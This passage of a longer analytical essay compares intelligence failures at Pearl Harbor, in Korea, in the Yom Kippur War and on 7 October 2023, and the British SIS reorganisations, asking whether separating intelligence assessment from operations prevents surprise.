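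Kimmel also had an estimator on his own staff, the fleet intelligence officer Edwin Layton. Layton's written duties, which he read out to Congress's Joint Committee on the Investigation of the Pearl Harbor Attack (1946), included evaluating information about the enemy. At the start of December, Japanese warships changed their radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six. On 2 December Layton's office told Kimmel that it had no reliable information on four Japanese aircraft carriers. Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters. Co-location worked here as its supporters would hope, since the contrary data reached Kimmel quickly, but he did not act on them.

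The Army in Hawaii discounted another report in a similar way. On 6 December the Federal Bureau of Investigation delivered a transcript of a telephone call in which someone in Japan asked a Honolulu resident about aircraft, searchlights and ships. An assistant intelligence officer took it to the Army commander, General Walter Short, and his intelligence chief. They told him he was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". The Navy set the transcript aside for its linguists, and Kimmel saw it only after the attack.

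If Stark had ruled against Turner, naval intelligence would probably have sent McCollum's message. But its director would still have thought Hawaii safe, and Kimmel would still not have seen Japan's request for reports on his ships. A central office that read all the decoded messages and could write to the commanders directly would have had a better chance of warning him, because one analyst could have considered that request together with the disappearance of Japan's carriers. The office might still have concluded that Japan would move south, but, as Grabo argued, a warning could be useful without calling an attack on Hawaii probable. The committee recommended centralised authority, clear responsibilities and the integration of Army and Navy intelligence.

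### Korea: the commander's estimator and a separate agency agree

Major General Charles Willoughby was intelligence chief to General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the United Nations forces in Korea from Tokyo. Willoughby answered to MacArthur and owed his position to him. In October 1950 American troops crossed the 38th parallel into North Korea and advanced towards the Yalu River, on the Chinese border. MacArthur planned to occupy the whole country, which could succeed only if China did not intervene in strength.

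There were many signs that China would enter the war. Willoughby's own summaries described large Chinese armies in Manchuria, just across the river. On 3 October Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told India's ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. Officials in Washington discounted the message, partly because they thought the ambassador too friendly to Beijing. From 25 October the advancing troops captured Chinese soldiers, and in early November Chinese forces badly damaged an American cavalry regiment at Unsan before withdrawing.

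American intelligence had collected these signs, and Willoughby's mistakes were mostly in interpreting them. In late October his staff argued that the best time for China to intervene had passed, since China would have done better to intervene while the North Korean army was still strong. Once the prisoners had proved that Chinese units were in Korea, he underestimated how many there were. On 24 November, as MacArthur began what he hoped would be his final offensive, Willoughby's staff estimated that there were between 40,000 and 71,000 Chinese troops in the country, when there were about 300,000. The Chinese marched at night, hid from aircraft by day and used unit names that made large formations look like small detachments, so honest error could account for much of the gap. Some officers later accused Willoughby of shading his reports to suit MacArthur, which the low figures are consistent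 with but do not prove.

The CIA provides a rough comparison, because it was outside MacArthur's chain of command and did not depend on him for money or promotions. On 12 October, the agency judged that full Chinese intervention was possible but not probable in 1950, unless the Soviet Union decided on a global war. Its analysts also believed that the best time for China to intervene had passed. Three days later, at Wake Island, MacArthur told President Truman that there was very little chance of intervention, partly because he too thought the best time had passed. The CIA had reached nearly the same conclusion even though it had no offensive to defend.

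The CIA depended on MacArthur's command for much of its battlefield information. In early November a CIA-led estimate put Chinese strength in Korea at 30,000 to 40,000 and warned that the fighting might grow into a general war. On 24 November, however, the agencies still found the evidence inconclusive on whether China had committed itself to a full-scale offensive. The main Chinese attack began the next day.

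Placing Willoughby's staff under the CIA would have removed one motive for a comforting answer, but it would not have changed the belief about China's best moment to intervene or improved the analysts' count of the troops. The analysts needed the original interrogation reports, more sources of their own across the Yalu, and more willingness to believe the prisoners to get a better count.

Mao Zedong ordered his forces to prepare to enter Korea on 8 October, suspended the move on 12 October and confirmed it the next day. On the day of the CIA's estimate, therefore, his decision belonged to Kent's class of things that nobody can yet know. By late November somebody did know the size of the Chinese force, and Willoughby's highest figure was still less than a quarter of it. At the Senate's 1951 hearings on his dismissal, MacArthur argued that a field commander could not be expected to discover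 whether China meant to go to war, and that Washington should have told him. As in the Navy ten years earlier, each headquarters could regard the most important judgement as the other's job.

### Yom Kippur: one office and its promise

In 1973, Israel's intelligence estimators worked for the army's General Staff rather than for the generals who would have to fight on the borders. Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev headed research in the Military Intelligence Branch under its director, Major General Eli Zeira, who answered to the chief of staff, David Elazar. The branch's assessments also went to the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, the prime minister, Golda Meir, and the cabinet. The Northern and Southern Commands and the navy had their own intelligence officers, but these did not direct Shalev's department. *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (Oren, 2022) explains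 that the army's intelligence chief had once been a colonel under the head of operations. By 1973, the army had made intelligence a full department of the General Staff under a general, which separated the estimators from operations but kept them within the army.

The Agranat Commission (1974), chaired by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, found that this department was the only body in Israel that did intelligence research. The Mossad, the country's foreign intelligence service, collected secrets abroad but had no formal duty to assess them. Ministers who doubted the army's assessment had no other office to consult.

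Israel's defence also depended on the department's warnings because the country could not afford a large standing army and relied on calling up civilians in an emergency. If a warning came too late, the small regular force would face the attack alone, but each false alarm took people away from their jobs. Zeira assured the army that he would detect any intention to launch an all-out war early enough for an orderly call-up. The army's planners relied on this promise and prepared no detailed plan for the regular troops to hold both fronts alone after a surprise attack.

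The commission found no basis for such an absolute promise. The promise also gave Zeira a reason not to admit that he might miss an attack, even though he commanded no divisions. Admitting it would have meant telling the army that its plans had no foundation.

### The conception and the warnings

The conception consisted of two propositions. The first was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, especially at the main airfields, and so paralyse the Israeli air force. The second was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. Together they allowed analysts to dismiss evidence from both borders. As long as Egypt lacked the aircraft, analysts could conclude that neither country would attack, however many tanks Syria moved forward, so a mistake about Egypt was enough to make them wrong about Syria too.

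The first proposition had once been well founded. Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, describes evidence from 1971 and 1972 that Egypt's own generals thought their forces too weak in the air. President Anwar Sadat then chose a more limited war that did not require long-range bombers. His army would cross the Suez Canal, stay within range of its anti-aircraft missiles and hold enough ground to restart diplomacy. The Soviet Union resumed large arms deliveries in early 1973. Israeli intelligence reported the new missiles accurately, but Israeli commanders still judged Egypt by what its generals had believed earlier.

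Reports that contradicted the conception arrived almost daily in the two weeks before the war.

| Date in 1973 | Report | Israeli reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 24–26 September | Syria masses tanks near the Golan Heights, where 31 missile batteries now provide cover, up from one in January | Dayan fears a local attack and reinforces the front |
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan secretly warns Meir | The warning adds to Dayan's worry, but nobody tells the Northern Command's intelligence officer about the meeting |
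| 29 September | Egypt practises division-level manoeuvres and stockpiles more ammunition than in any earlier report | Zeira treats this as part of an exercise |
| 1 October | Observers on the canal see Egyptian troops clearing mines and bringing up bridging equipment | The research department keeps to the same explanation |
| 4 October | Photographs show an unprecedented Egyptian build-up, and Soviet aircraft arrive to evacuate advisers' families | Dayan begins to expect war on both fronts, while Zeira's branch keeps its estimate |
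| Night of 5–6 October | A Mossad source in Egypt warns of war at sunset | At about 4.30 a.m. Zeira announces that war will begin at 18.00 |

On 5 October the Intelligence Branch was becoming less confident, but its summary still described war as a "low probability" and even "lower than low". Ministers could not tell from either phrase whether the chance was 1% or 15%, a difference that would have mattered to anyone deciding whether to call up some reservists. The attack came at about 14.00 on 6 October, nine and a half hours after Zeira gave notice of it and four hours earlier than he had said it would.

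One dissent never reached the research department. Lieutenant Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in the Southern Command, wrote a paper on 1 October arguing that the Egyptian deployment pointed to preparations for war despite the exercise. On 3 October he wrote another on signs that the exercise was a cover. His superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, left his conclusions out of the command's own report. Zeira learned of the papers only after the war.

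Gedaliah accepted the conception, which came from the central research department, so a junior officer's doubts had to pass through someone who deferred to the official view. The Southern Command was an operational unit, but it had little to gain from filtering out bad news, because its own soldiers were on the canal.

Other doubters also worked close to the forces. Intelligence officers in the Northern Command thought Syria was preparing to attack, and the head of naval intelligence reached a similar conclusion from changes in the Egyptian fleet. The Mossad's director, Zvi Zamir, also disagreed with the low estimate. The military officers saw fewer of the secret sources than Shalev's department did, which may have helped them, since the conception had grown out of those sources. Kent expected analysts attached to operational units to lose their objectivity, but some of these officers noticed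 signs that Shalev's department, which was further from the forces, had explained away.

### The commission's three reasons and a rival account

The Agranat Commission gave three reasons for the failure. Zeira and his researchers clung to the conception after it had become obsolete. Zeira had promised the army a warning that he could not guarantee. In the last days before the war, the branch explained away many warning reports by treating the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise like earlier ones. The third reason follows largely from the first, but the promise was a separate fault. Even with an open-minded research department, the army would have been in danger if it had no plan for a late warning.

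The commissioners also criticised Zeira for failing to use additional means of collection. Israel had secret listening devices in Egypt, and Zeira told the commission that he regarded them as his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. The branch ran them for only a few hours shortly before the war and heard nothing unusual, which reassured leaders. Zeira's critics say that he refused to operate them earlier because he thought an attack unlikely and did not want to put them at risk, which he denied. If the critics are right, the conception kept him from using the devices that were supposed to reveal its errors.

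Ben-Zvi shifts much of the blame from the estimate of Arab intentions to the leaders' overconfidence in Israel's forces. He argues that by the morning of 5 October nearly all Israel's leaders except Zeira expected war, but thought the regular army and the air force could contain it. They underestimated how well Egypt's missiles would keep Israeli aircraft away from the canal. In his account, they had received reports about the missiles but did not grasp what they meant. On the morning of 6 October, Dayan still opposed full mobilisation and a first strike. Meir also rejected the strike, but she approved a large call-up less than five hours before the attack.

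The argument is more convincing for Syria than for Egypt. Dayan acted on his fears in the north, where the Seventh Armoured Brigade grew from 70 tanks to 188 by 5 October. For the southern front, Ben-Zvi relies partly on dating Zamir's decisive warning to early on 5 October. The commission's chronology fits better with a warning during the following night, because in it Zeira announced at 4.30 a.m. on 6 October, on the basis of new intelligence, that war was coming. That leaves less reason to think the leaders had accepted a full day ahead that there would be a two-front war. Ben-Zvi also takes some of Dayan's statements from a book by his former aide, who had a reason to portray Dayan as alert.

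Even so, his account identifies a problem that a separate estimator might have made worse. Whether Egyptian missiles could hold off the Israeli air force depended on both sides' forces. A research department that studied only the enemy could count the missiles, but to judge how they would perform in battle, it needed frank information from Israel's own pilots and planners.

A second research staff would have had a reasonable chance of changing the warning. Zamir already doubted the official estimate, and a staff under him could have given Meir a contrary judgement in writing. It would have needed the reports from the canal, and it would have had to avoid starting from the conception, which the American agencies had failed to do. A right for junior officers to send dissents past their superiors would have got Siman-Tov's papers past Gedaliah. If the papers had then gone to Shalev's department,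 it would probably have attributed the activity they described to an exercise, as it did with the reports of bridging equipment. Elazar or Dayan might have taken them more seriously.

Oren is less hopeful, arguing that several competing assessments don't guarantee that ministers will choose the right one, and that Meir and Dayan already had enough indications to act. In his view, they thought that acting would be worse than waiting, especially three weeks before an election, and were confident that the army could easily repel an invasion. The commission held that Elazar should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of the week, simply because the enemy forces on alert had grown so large compared with Israel's own. This precaution required no new office, and basing mobilisation on what Israel's neighbours were able to do would have made the estimate of their intentions less important.

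### What a post-mortem can prove

An inquiry can establish who held a report, when they received it and whether they passed it on. Investigators could show, for instance, that Kimmel did not receive the Japanese request for reports on his ships, but it is much harder to show that he would have acted on it. The Central Intelligence Group noted that the items pointing to Pearl Harbor seemed more important in hindsight than they had at the time, and many witnesses said that these items were a very small part of the information available.

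Witnesses also have their own interests. Turner and McCollum disagreed about a single sheet of paper. Zeira and Shalev later blamed the collectors for failing to supply the most relevant information. Zamir said he had reported Sadat's change of strategy before the war, and Zeira denied it. When no document survives, an inquiry may have to choose between the accounts of two people who both want to clear their names.

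The members of a commission can have preconceptions too. Yigael Yadin, a former chief of staff who sat on the Agranat Commission, and the official Zeev Sherf had recommended in 1963 that the Mossad and the foreign ministry should have research staffs. The government did not act on their report. Ten years later the commission proposed much the same remedy. Yadin may have been right both times, but he did not derive the idea from the evidence of 1973. Oren goes further and accuses the commissioners of protecting Meir and Dayan at the generals' expense. The commission did limit itself to the ministers' direct responsibility, and it found that Dayan had not been obliged to order precautions beyond those his military advisers recommended. Oren also claims that Yadin went easy on Meir because he hoped to join her cabinet, but the commission's findings cannot confirm that motive.

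According to the IDF and Defense Establishment Archive's *The "Agranat Commission" Report*, the commissioners decided that they were not qualified to examine the whole war and confined their last report to particular events. They condemned the researchers' rigid attachment to the conception and recommended the removal of Zeira, Shalev and Elazar, but they paid much less attention to how the department tested its assumptions, compared rival explanations or decided that an assumption had failed.

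That omission makes the monopoly harder to judge as a cause. Zeira later said that the evacuation of the Soviet families had troubled him because he had no clear explanation for it. If the department had written down its assumptions, as Shlaim later proposed, news of the evacuation might have forced it to review them that night, with no change to the organisation. A second staff with the same habits of reasoning could have repeated the mistake. Shalev returned to these questions in INSS's 2010 book *Israel's Intelligence Assessment before the Yom Kippur War*, which covers improvements in method and the kinds of judgement that governments should not ask of an intelligence branch.

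The inquiries also did not compare the failures with the times when the same arrangement had worked. The conception appeared to pass several tests before October 1973, most recently in May, when Zeira held to his estimate that war was unlikely and no war came. The same branch had failed to warn of an Egyptian deployment near the border in 1960 and had misread the approach of war in 1967. The commission had to explain one disaster and had only Israel's files. To decide whether the monopoly made failure more likely, it would have needed to compare all these occasions with the record of a country that faced similar threats but had several assessment staffs.

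## Israel's reforms after 1974 and the surprise of October 2023

Israel is rare in having suffered two comparable surprises with an attempt at reform in between. In 1973 only the army's Intelligence Branch, usually called Aman, produced intelligence estimates for the government. Fifty years later four Israeli agencies had their own analysts, and Aman had an office whose job was to argue against the official view. Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that governed the Gaza Strip, still took Israel by surprise on 7 October 2023. Whether this counts as evidence against separating assessment from operations depends on how far Israel had actually separated them.

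### What two committees proposed

Israel had rival intelligence assessors long before 1973. Oren (2022), in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, recalls that foreign ministers and their diplomats led strategic assessment for most of the state's first two decades. Isser Harel, who ran both the Mossad and the domestic security service, the Shin Bet, twice challenged Aman for being too optimistic, first about a Soviet threat in 1956 and then about German rocket scientists working for Egypt in the early 1960s. Harel fell out with the prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, over the scientists and had to resign.

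Ben-Gurion was both prime minister and defence minister, so he received the army's intelligence directly. He worried that a successor who was only prime minister would depend on the defence minister for information. Shortly before leaving office in 1963, he asked Yigael Yadin and Zeev Sherf to review the system. According to Roll's *Who Should Provide Israel with Strategic Warning?* (2025), they recommended strengthening the foreign ministry's research department as a counterweight to Aman, and appointing an intelligence adviser to help the prime minister reach independent judgements.

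Roll says these proposals were largely not carried out, while Oren gives the next prime minister, Levi Eshkol, a little more credit. Eshkol moved the Shin Bet from the defence ministry to his own office. For a time he also had a "general advisor", first Sherf and then Harel, who attended the intelligence chiefs' meetings. Harel clashed with the chiefs and with Eshkol, and the post was abolished. Eshkol and his successor, Golda Meir, went back to relying on Aman for national assessments.

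The Agranat Commission revived both proposals in 1974. It also wanted the Mossad to have an analysis unit and Aman to confine its research to military questions. The reforms that followed also created a review department inside Aman.

| Proposed change | What happened |
|---|---|
| Intelligence adviser to the prime minister, outside the army | Eshkol tried a version in the 1960s, but no lasting post followed the 1974 report |
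| Stronger research department in the foreign ministry | It grew briefly later in the 1970s, when Moshe Dayan was foreign minister |
| Analysis unit in the Mossad | The Mossad set one up and kept it |
| Aman to study military questions only | Aman went on leading political assessment too |
| Review department to challenge Aman's assessments | Aman set one up under its own chief |

The changes that added a unit to an existing agency lasted, but the proposals to take authority from Aman, or to give the prime minister a staff able to overrule it, did not.

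### Why the army kept the lead

Zvi Zamir, who headed the Mossad in 1973, later blamed both Aman and the politicians. In Roll's summary of his account, Aman resisted losing its position. The defence minister, Shimon Peres, and the foreign minister, Yigal Allon, did not want the prime minister, Yitzhak Rabin, to gain the control over intelligence that the reforms would have given him. Rabin did not think the matter worth a quarrel. Zamir was not a neutral witness, since he had led a rival service, but later governments treated similar proposals in much the same way.

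In 2004, after Israeli intelligence had misjudged Iraq's weapons, a parliamentary committee under Yuval Steinitz recommended giving political assessment to the Mossad and turning Unit 8200, Aman's large signals intelligence unit, into a civilian agency. A committee under Dan Meridor, which reviewed Israel's whole security doctrine, wanted an intelligence staff close to the prime minister and cabinet. Governments carried out neither plan. The Winograd Commission, which examined the 2006 war in Lebanon, advised that Aman should improve its political analysis as long as nobody could replace it as the national estimator, whose judgement the government treats as authoritative.

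There were also practical arguments for leaving Aman in charge. Israel's most urgent threats are military and close to its borders, and two former Aman officers, Shmuel Even and Amos Granit, warned that moving the centre of assessment to a civilian body would be expensive. Jones and Pinfold (2025), in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, note that Aman takes most of the country's intelligence budget and that Unit 8200 is still part of it. A civilian estimator would therefore have depended on the army for much of its raw data. Oren adds that new research units had to recruit from the same limited pool of officers, the problem Lippmann wanted to avoid by recruiting separately.

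Ministers did not always welcome a choice of assessments either. Oren describes Dayan complaining in 1973 that Aman's briefer had given him a different account of Iraqi forces from the one in its written paper. After the war, a new head of Aman, Shlomo Gazit, presented Dayan with 18 options for what Syria might do next. Gazit avoided false confidence, but so many options give a minister little help in deciding whether to call up reserves.

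After 2006, while committees were asking for more distance between national assessment and the army, Aman moved closer to operations. It set up an operational division to get intelligence and targets to fighting units in real time. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of Aman who became chief of staff, extended this approach across the army. Jones and Pinfold credit the approach with some of Israel's successes against Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in 2024. They also argue that it weakened strategic warning, and that Gaza got less attention than Lebanon and Iran. One intelligence officer wrote that his colleagues had known about every barrel of fuel reaching Iraq and Syria but nothing about the hundreds of Hamas special forces who came out of Khan Yunis, a city in Gaza.

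By 2016 Zamir accepted that ministers heard from every agency, including about their disagreements. But in *Intelligence in the Prime Minister's Bureau* (2016), he called this "pluralism on paper", because the agencies exchanged finished assessments without arguing over the reports behind them. A committee of agency heads, chaired by the director of the Mossad, sometimes met weekly but often less frequently. Benjamin Netanyahu had set up a National Security Council during his first term as prime minister, partly to break Aman's monopoly, but Jones and Pinfold describe the council as a rubber stamp.

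### An office for the opposite view

Aman's review department is known as Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite seems true". It is a permanent devil's advocate. Its officers look for weak assumptions in assessments by Aman's research department and write papers arguing for other interpretations. In principle this could correct preconceptions that analysts sincerely hold.

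The department answers to the head of Aman, whose assessments it is supposed to criticise, so it has much less independence than its job requires. An opinion article in The Jerusalem Post by a former deputy foreign minister argues that an officer in this position finds it hard to advance, because promotion depends on the people the officer criticises. The article also reports that the department stayed small while Unit 8200 grew rapidly. Its staff had too much material to cover, so they worked mainly from research summaries rather than raw reports. This weakens the department considerably, because it cannot notice reports the summaries leave out.

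An Aman officer gave Israel's Channel 12 an even bleaker account in early 2024. According to *Israel's Intelligence Failure Prior to 7 October 2023* (Wagner, 2024), she said that the "department" was a single officer who lacked the resources for deep research and whose work was seldom seriously discussed. She also said that the head of Aman, Aharon Haliva, resisted opinions that contradicted his own. She was one anonymous source speaking during a bitter argument over blame, and Wagner suspects that someone chose such leaks to keep attention on the army. But the article in The Jerusalem Post also describes a small office on the margins, and mentions a study by three Israeli researchers who reached a similar conclusion in March 2023, seven months before the attack.

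Little is public about the department's earlier record, though Wagner cites research suggesting that it has improved some decisions. Its best-documented warning came about a week before 7 October, when the heads of the review and research departments discussed with Haliva a paper that disputed his view that Hamas wanted quiet. It argued that Hamas had reasons to act because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations and the rival Palestinian Authority was recovering in the West Bank. It described shootings and kidnappings as likely but did not predict an invasion.

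Many people received the paper, so the department could evidently circulate its dissent, but the dissent had no effect. The paper was right about Hamas's motives but greatly underestimated the scale of the attack. Unit 8200 and the soldiers watching the border held the most alarming evidence, and Wagner could not establish whether the paper's authors had seen it. If they had not, the paper shows how much a good critic can work out by reasoning about motives without the raw data.

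### Jericho Wall

On 7 October thousands of attackers broke through the Gaza border, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. Israeli officials had long believed that Hamas was deterred because it valued its rule over Gaza and the Strip's economic recovery too much to risk a large war. In December 2022 Haliva had said publicly that he expected the quiet after the fighting of May 2021 to last five years.

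For years before the attack, the army had a version of Hamas's plan, which it called Jericho Wall. Felesteen's *رئيس فريق التحقيق بوثيقة "جدار أريحا" يقرّ: فشلنا في فهم حماس*, an Arabic article from July 2026 that relays reporting by Israel's public broadcaster, traces how the army handled it. The army received intelligence in 2016 and 2017 about a plan to break through the Gaza Division's defences. In 2018 it issued guidelines for studying the threat, but no serious preparations followed. A detailed version of the plan reached Aman in 2022, and that May the Gaza Division's intelligence staff circulated an analysis with maps and a description of the planned assault. The heads of Aman, the Operations Directorate and the Southern Command saw the document but did not know about the earlier versions, so they treated it as a new idea rather than the latest stage of a plan Hamas had been developing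 for years.

In *'Jericho Wall'*, a report from February 2026, Ynet said most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described forces Hamas hoped to build. Herzi Halevi became chief of staff in January 2023 and visited the Southern Command that month, but no officer there told him about Jericho Wall. He had previously headed Aman and the Southern Command, and he has said he first learned of the plan after the war began. Ynet also reported that Netanyahu received information about an early version in 2018. Jones and Pinfold, writing a year before Ynet's report, knew of no evidence that anyone had told the political leaders about the plan.

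Most of the people who saw Hamas rehearse the plan were junior. Young women soldiers monitoring the border cameras reported drills with drones and attacks on mock tanks. In Unit 8200, a non-commissioned officer known publicly only as V. compared the drills with the document and concluded that Hamas was practising it. Hanauer and Connell (2024), in *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, quote her warning that it was "no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel replied that her scenario sounded imaginary to him. The Southern Command's senior intelligence officer dismissed the border soldiers' reports as alarmist, although he had complained in May 2023 that Unit 8200 was collecting too little on Gaza.

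A technical change may also have kept V.'s work from reaching the right people. Wagner reports that an internal Unit 8200 review described a new system that pooled the unit's data for analysts to search. Previously, collectors had sent important findings to senior officers. Under the new system, analysts had to know what to search for, and one junior analyst did not know the technical term for the kind of data that would have shown unusual activity in Gaza. The warning could therefore have stayed unseen in a database even if everyone in the chain had acted in good faith.

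### What the reviews found

The army published parts of its review in February 2025. According to Roll's summary, the review found that Aman believed Hamas was deterred and that the group's leader in Gaza, Yahya Sinwar, wanted quiet. Officers had contrary data, including some from the last hours before the attack, but did not use them to question these assumptions. The Shin Bet published part of its review the following month. It admitted that it had largely failed to read the signs of an attack and had collected too little intelligence inside Gaza in earlier years. Haaretz also reported that the service said it had recommended acting against Hamas. This does not show that the Shin Bet had rejected the belief that Hamas was deterred, because a service can favour striking an enemy without expecting the enemy to strike first.

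A committee of former officers under Major General Sami Turgeman then examined 25 of the army's inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. *'Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness'* (Lappin, 2025) reports that the committee's main findings, published in November 2025, included a severe failure to understand Hamas and a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall. The committee held that a shortage of information did not cause the surprise, and that proper analysis of the direct intelligence could have led to an alert. It faulted the General Staff, the Operations Directorate and the Southern Command as well as Aman. On this account, filtering happened mainly when intelligence was interpreted, although the Shin Bet's admission shows that collection had suffered too.

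The chief of staff appointed another retired general, Roni Numa, to investigate Jericho Wall specifically. In July 2026, before finishing his work, Numa spoke publicly about why the army had not understood plans that had been available to it for almost ten years. "We failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas," he said, according to Israel National News' *October 7th massacre*. He also criticised officers who had thought that speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the local culture. According to Felesteen, his preliminary findings were that the belief in deterrence had lasted under three chiefs of staff and several heads of Aman and the Southern Command.

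Most of these inquiries were carried out by organisations investigating themselves, and they reported little about ministers. Benson (2026), in *Knesset takes step toward state inquiry into Oct. 7 attack*, notes that the military inquiries did not examine the political leadership's decisions. Netanyahu has opposed a state commission with judicially appointed members, arguing that it would be biased, but on 25 November 2026 parliament voted 65 to 50 in a preliminary reading to create one. The bill needed three more readings, and the commission would have a year to produce an interim report. Until then, there are no official findings on what the ministers knew comparable with those on the generals.

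### Was separation ever tried?

Critics of Aman's dominance can argue that Israel never really tested separation. Aman remained the lead estimator and part of the army, the official critic worked for Aman, and the prime minister had no strong assessment staff. Hanauer and Connell also found that the Mossad and the Shin Bet provided little analysis of emerging threats from Gaza. If so, the government had little more than one serious estimate of those threats, even with several intelligence agencies.

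The Shin Bet is the difficulty for this argument, because it was independent of the army and still reached much the same conclusion. It answered to the prime minister, collected its own intelligence and shared responsibility for assessing Gaza with Aman, which no longer had the monopoly it held in 1973. Channel 12 reported that a Shin Bet informant passed on accurate details of the plan, including the date, two months before the attack. The service judged the information "not meaningful" because the source was new and untested. On the night of 6 October, Shin Bet and army officials discussed signs of an infiltration and sent a few specialist units south, but did not alert the troops on the border.

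This supports the other reading, that almost no arrangement of offices would have protected warnings from a belief shared across the system. Wagner cites a report that the Mossad and the Shin Bet studied the same raw material as Aman and independently agreed that Hamas was deterred. In 1973 Zamir at least doubted the official estimate, but Roll finds no senior figure who spent the months before October 2023 promoting a different view.

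The three agencies may not have concluded independently that Hamas was deterred, though. The Mossad and the Shin Bet both answered to Netanyahu, whose policy towards the Palestinians relied on Hamas being contained. Israel let Qatari money into Gaza, and critics accuse Netanyahu of wanting Hamas strong enough to weaken the Palestinian Authority, which he denies. The belief in deterrence also helped to justify moving three battalions from Gaza to the West Bank in the weeks before the attack. Jones and Pinfold conclude that the agencies conformed to assumptions set by the Prime Minister's Office. If so, their agreement provided little more confirmation than one agency's assessment would have.

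It is harder to tell whether the agencies deferred to Netanyahu or agreed with him. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph suggested soon after the attack that senior officials may have kept quiet about his policy partly to protect their jobs. But the same officials gave him other unwelcome news in 2023. The head of the Shin Bet wrote to him in July that war was becoming more likely because enemies saw Israel as divided over his plans to change the courts. Aman's head of research warned him at least twice that conflict could soon break out. Netanyahu and his associates dismissed such warnings as scaremongering. Officials who told him that his main domestic policy endangered the country would probably also have told him that Hamas was about to invade, had they believed it. So honest preconception seems a better explanation than fear, at least at the top, although a belief that suited the government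 would have been easier to keep. Lower down, Jones and Pinfold report that some intelligence officers censored information that might have challenged the prevailing view.

So the case is stronger evidence against pluralism as a remedy than against separation. Another agency that answered to the same prime minister, read the same summaries and recruited from the same pool of officers would probably also have concluded that Hamas was deterred. Israel did not try an office that had access to all the raw data, ran no operations and had the right to report to people with no stake in the policy.

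Such an office could realistically have helped in two ways. Its permanent staff could have kept all the versions of Jericho Wall in one file, and would have seen in 2022 that the plan was becoming more practical. The office could also have received V.'s analysis directly, without the approval of an officer who thought it imaginary. She and the border soldiers worked close to the raw evidence, as Siman-Tov had in 1973, and in both cases their superiors stopped the warning. But the new staff might have shared those superiors' beliefs, and they would have had limited intelligence to read because the government gave Gaza low priority.

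### Who should be the national estimator?

Proposals for change differ mainly in whom the new estimators would answer to. In 2016 Zamir proposed a "Pluralistic Desk" in the prime minister's bureau, with seven or eight experienced people who would come from the different agencies but no longer be subordinate to them. They would see the relevant reports. He thought such a desk would have dealt with the threat from Hamas's attack tunnels, which no agency took responsibility for before the Gaza war of 2014. The desk would have given Meir a second opinion in 1973, but in 2023 it would have worked for the prime minister, the politician whose policy most depended on Hamas being deterred.

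Wagner proposes a professional national staff, modelled on Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, that would draw on every agency and answer questions from any cabinet minister. The article in The Jerusalem Post goes further, proposing an oversight body established by law, with unrestricted access to raw data and a duty to report to parliament's foreign affairs and defence committee as well as to ministers. This would make it harder for one leader to ignore a contrary judgement. But having more readers would put secret sources at greater risk, and agencies that fear leaks may find ways to withhold their best material.

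Roll wants a thorough examination of Aman's role but does not call for its replacement. Oren expects more from appointing good people, free of ideological loyalties, than from reorganisation. That is reasonable, but in Israel the generals and ministers who usually choose these people are the ones whose beliefs they would need to question.

Hanan Shai, a retired colonel quoted by both Roll and Lappin, argues that Israel should depend less on estimators and that its army must be able to defeat an enemy even when the warning fails. Ben-Gurion took a similar view in 1958, when he told his cabinet that he would not risk the country's existence on a theory about what its neighbours might do. Preparing for the worst on every border would be expensive for a country that relies on reservists. At the Gaza border in October 2023, however, Israel could have taken a cheaper precaution of this kind by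 leaving the three battalions in place over the holiday.

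## How British and American services changed the distance between assessment and operations

Unlike Israel, Britain and the United States changed the distance between assessment and operations several times, in both directions. The longest record concerns Britain's Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, also known as MI6), which recruits and runs agents abroad. The Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of agency heads and senior officials, produces national estimates rather than SIS, using drafts from the Assessments Staff in the Cabinet Office. But the committee relies on somebody in SIS to decide how far to trust each agent.

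### The officers who checked the reports

For most of its history, SIS was divided into Production and Requirements. Production officers ran the agents. Requirements officers told Production what the government wanted to know, checked the intelligence it collected and sent it to the ministries. Davies (2005), in *A Critical Look at Britain's Spy Machinery*, compares Requirements to a company's marketing and quality-control departments combined.

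If the railway clerk in the river example worked for SIS, a Production officer would meet him and write up his story. A Requirements officer would ask whether the clerk had seen the bridge sections himself or heard about them from a colleague, and would mark the report accordingly. The Production officer has reasons to judge the clerk generously, because he has spent months winning his trust and now feels loyal to him. A retired senior officer told Davies that this bond tends to "make sheep out of goats", making weak sources look like good ones, and that Requirements officers had to keep the two apart.

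Requirements began shortly after the First World War with staff on loan from the War Office, the Admiralty and the Foreign Office, who lobbied inside SIS for the intelligence their departments wanted. SIS later filled more of the posts itself, but the director of Requirements still sat on its board beside the director of Production. Requirements, which did the checking, lost this position in stages from the mid-1970s.

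| Period | What SIS changed | What Requirements lost |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | The chief, Sir Maurice Oldfield, organised Requirements by region and moved the armed services' representatives into a separate secretariat | Its director no longer had the weight of the three services and the Ministry of Defence behind him |
| Late 1970s | SIS seated the Requirements and Production sections for each region together | Physical distance from the officers whose agents it judged |
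| 1979 | Under Sir Arthur Franks, SIS merged the two directorates because Requirements had become too small to stand alone | Its own director, since a deputy now ran it under the head of both sides |
| 1990s | After the Cold War, SIS abolished the deputy's post and put the checkers under the regional controllers who ran operations | Its separate chain of command, and its role in representing SIS when officials drafted national assessments |

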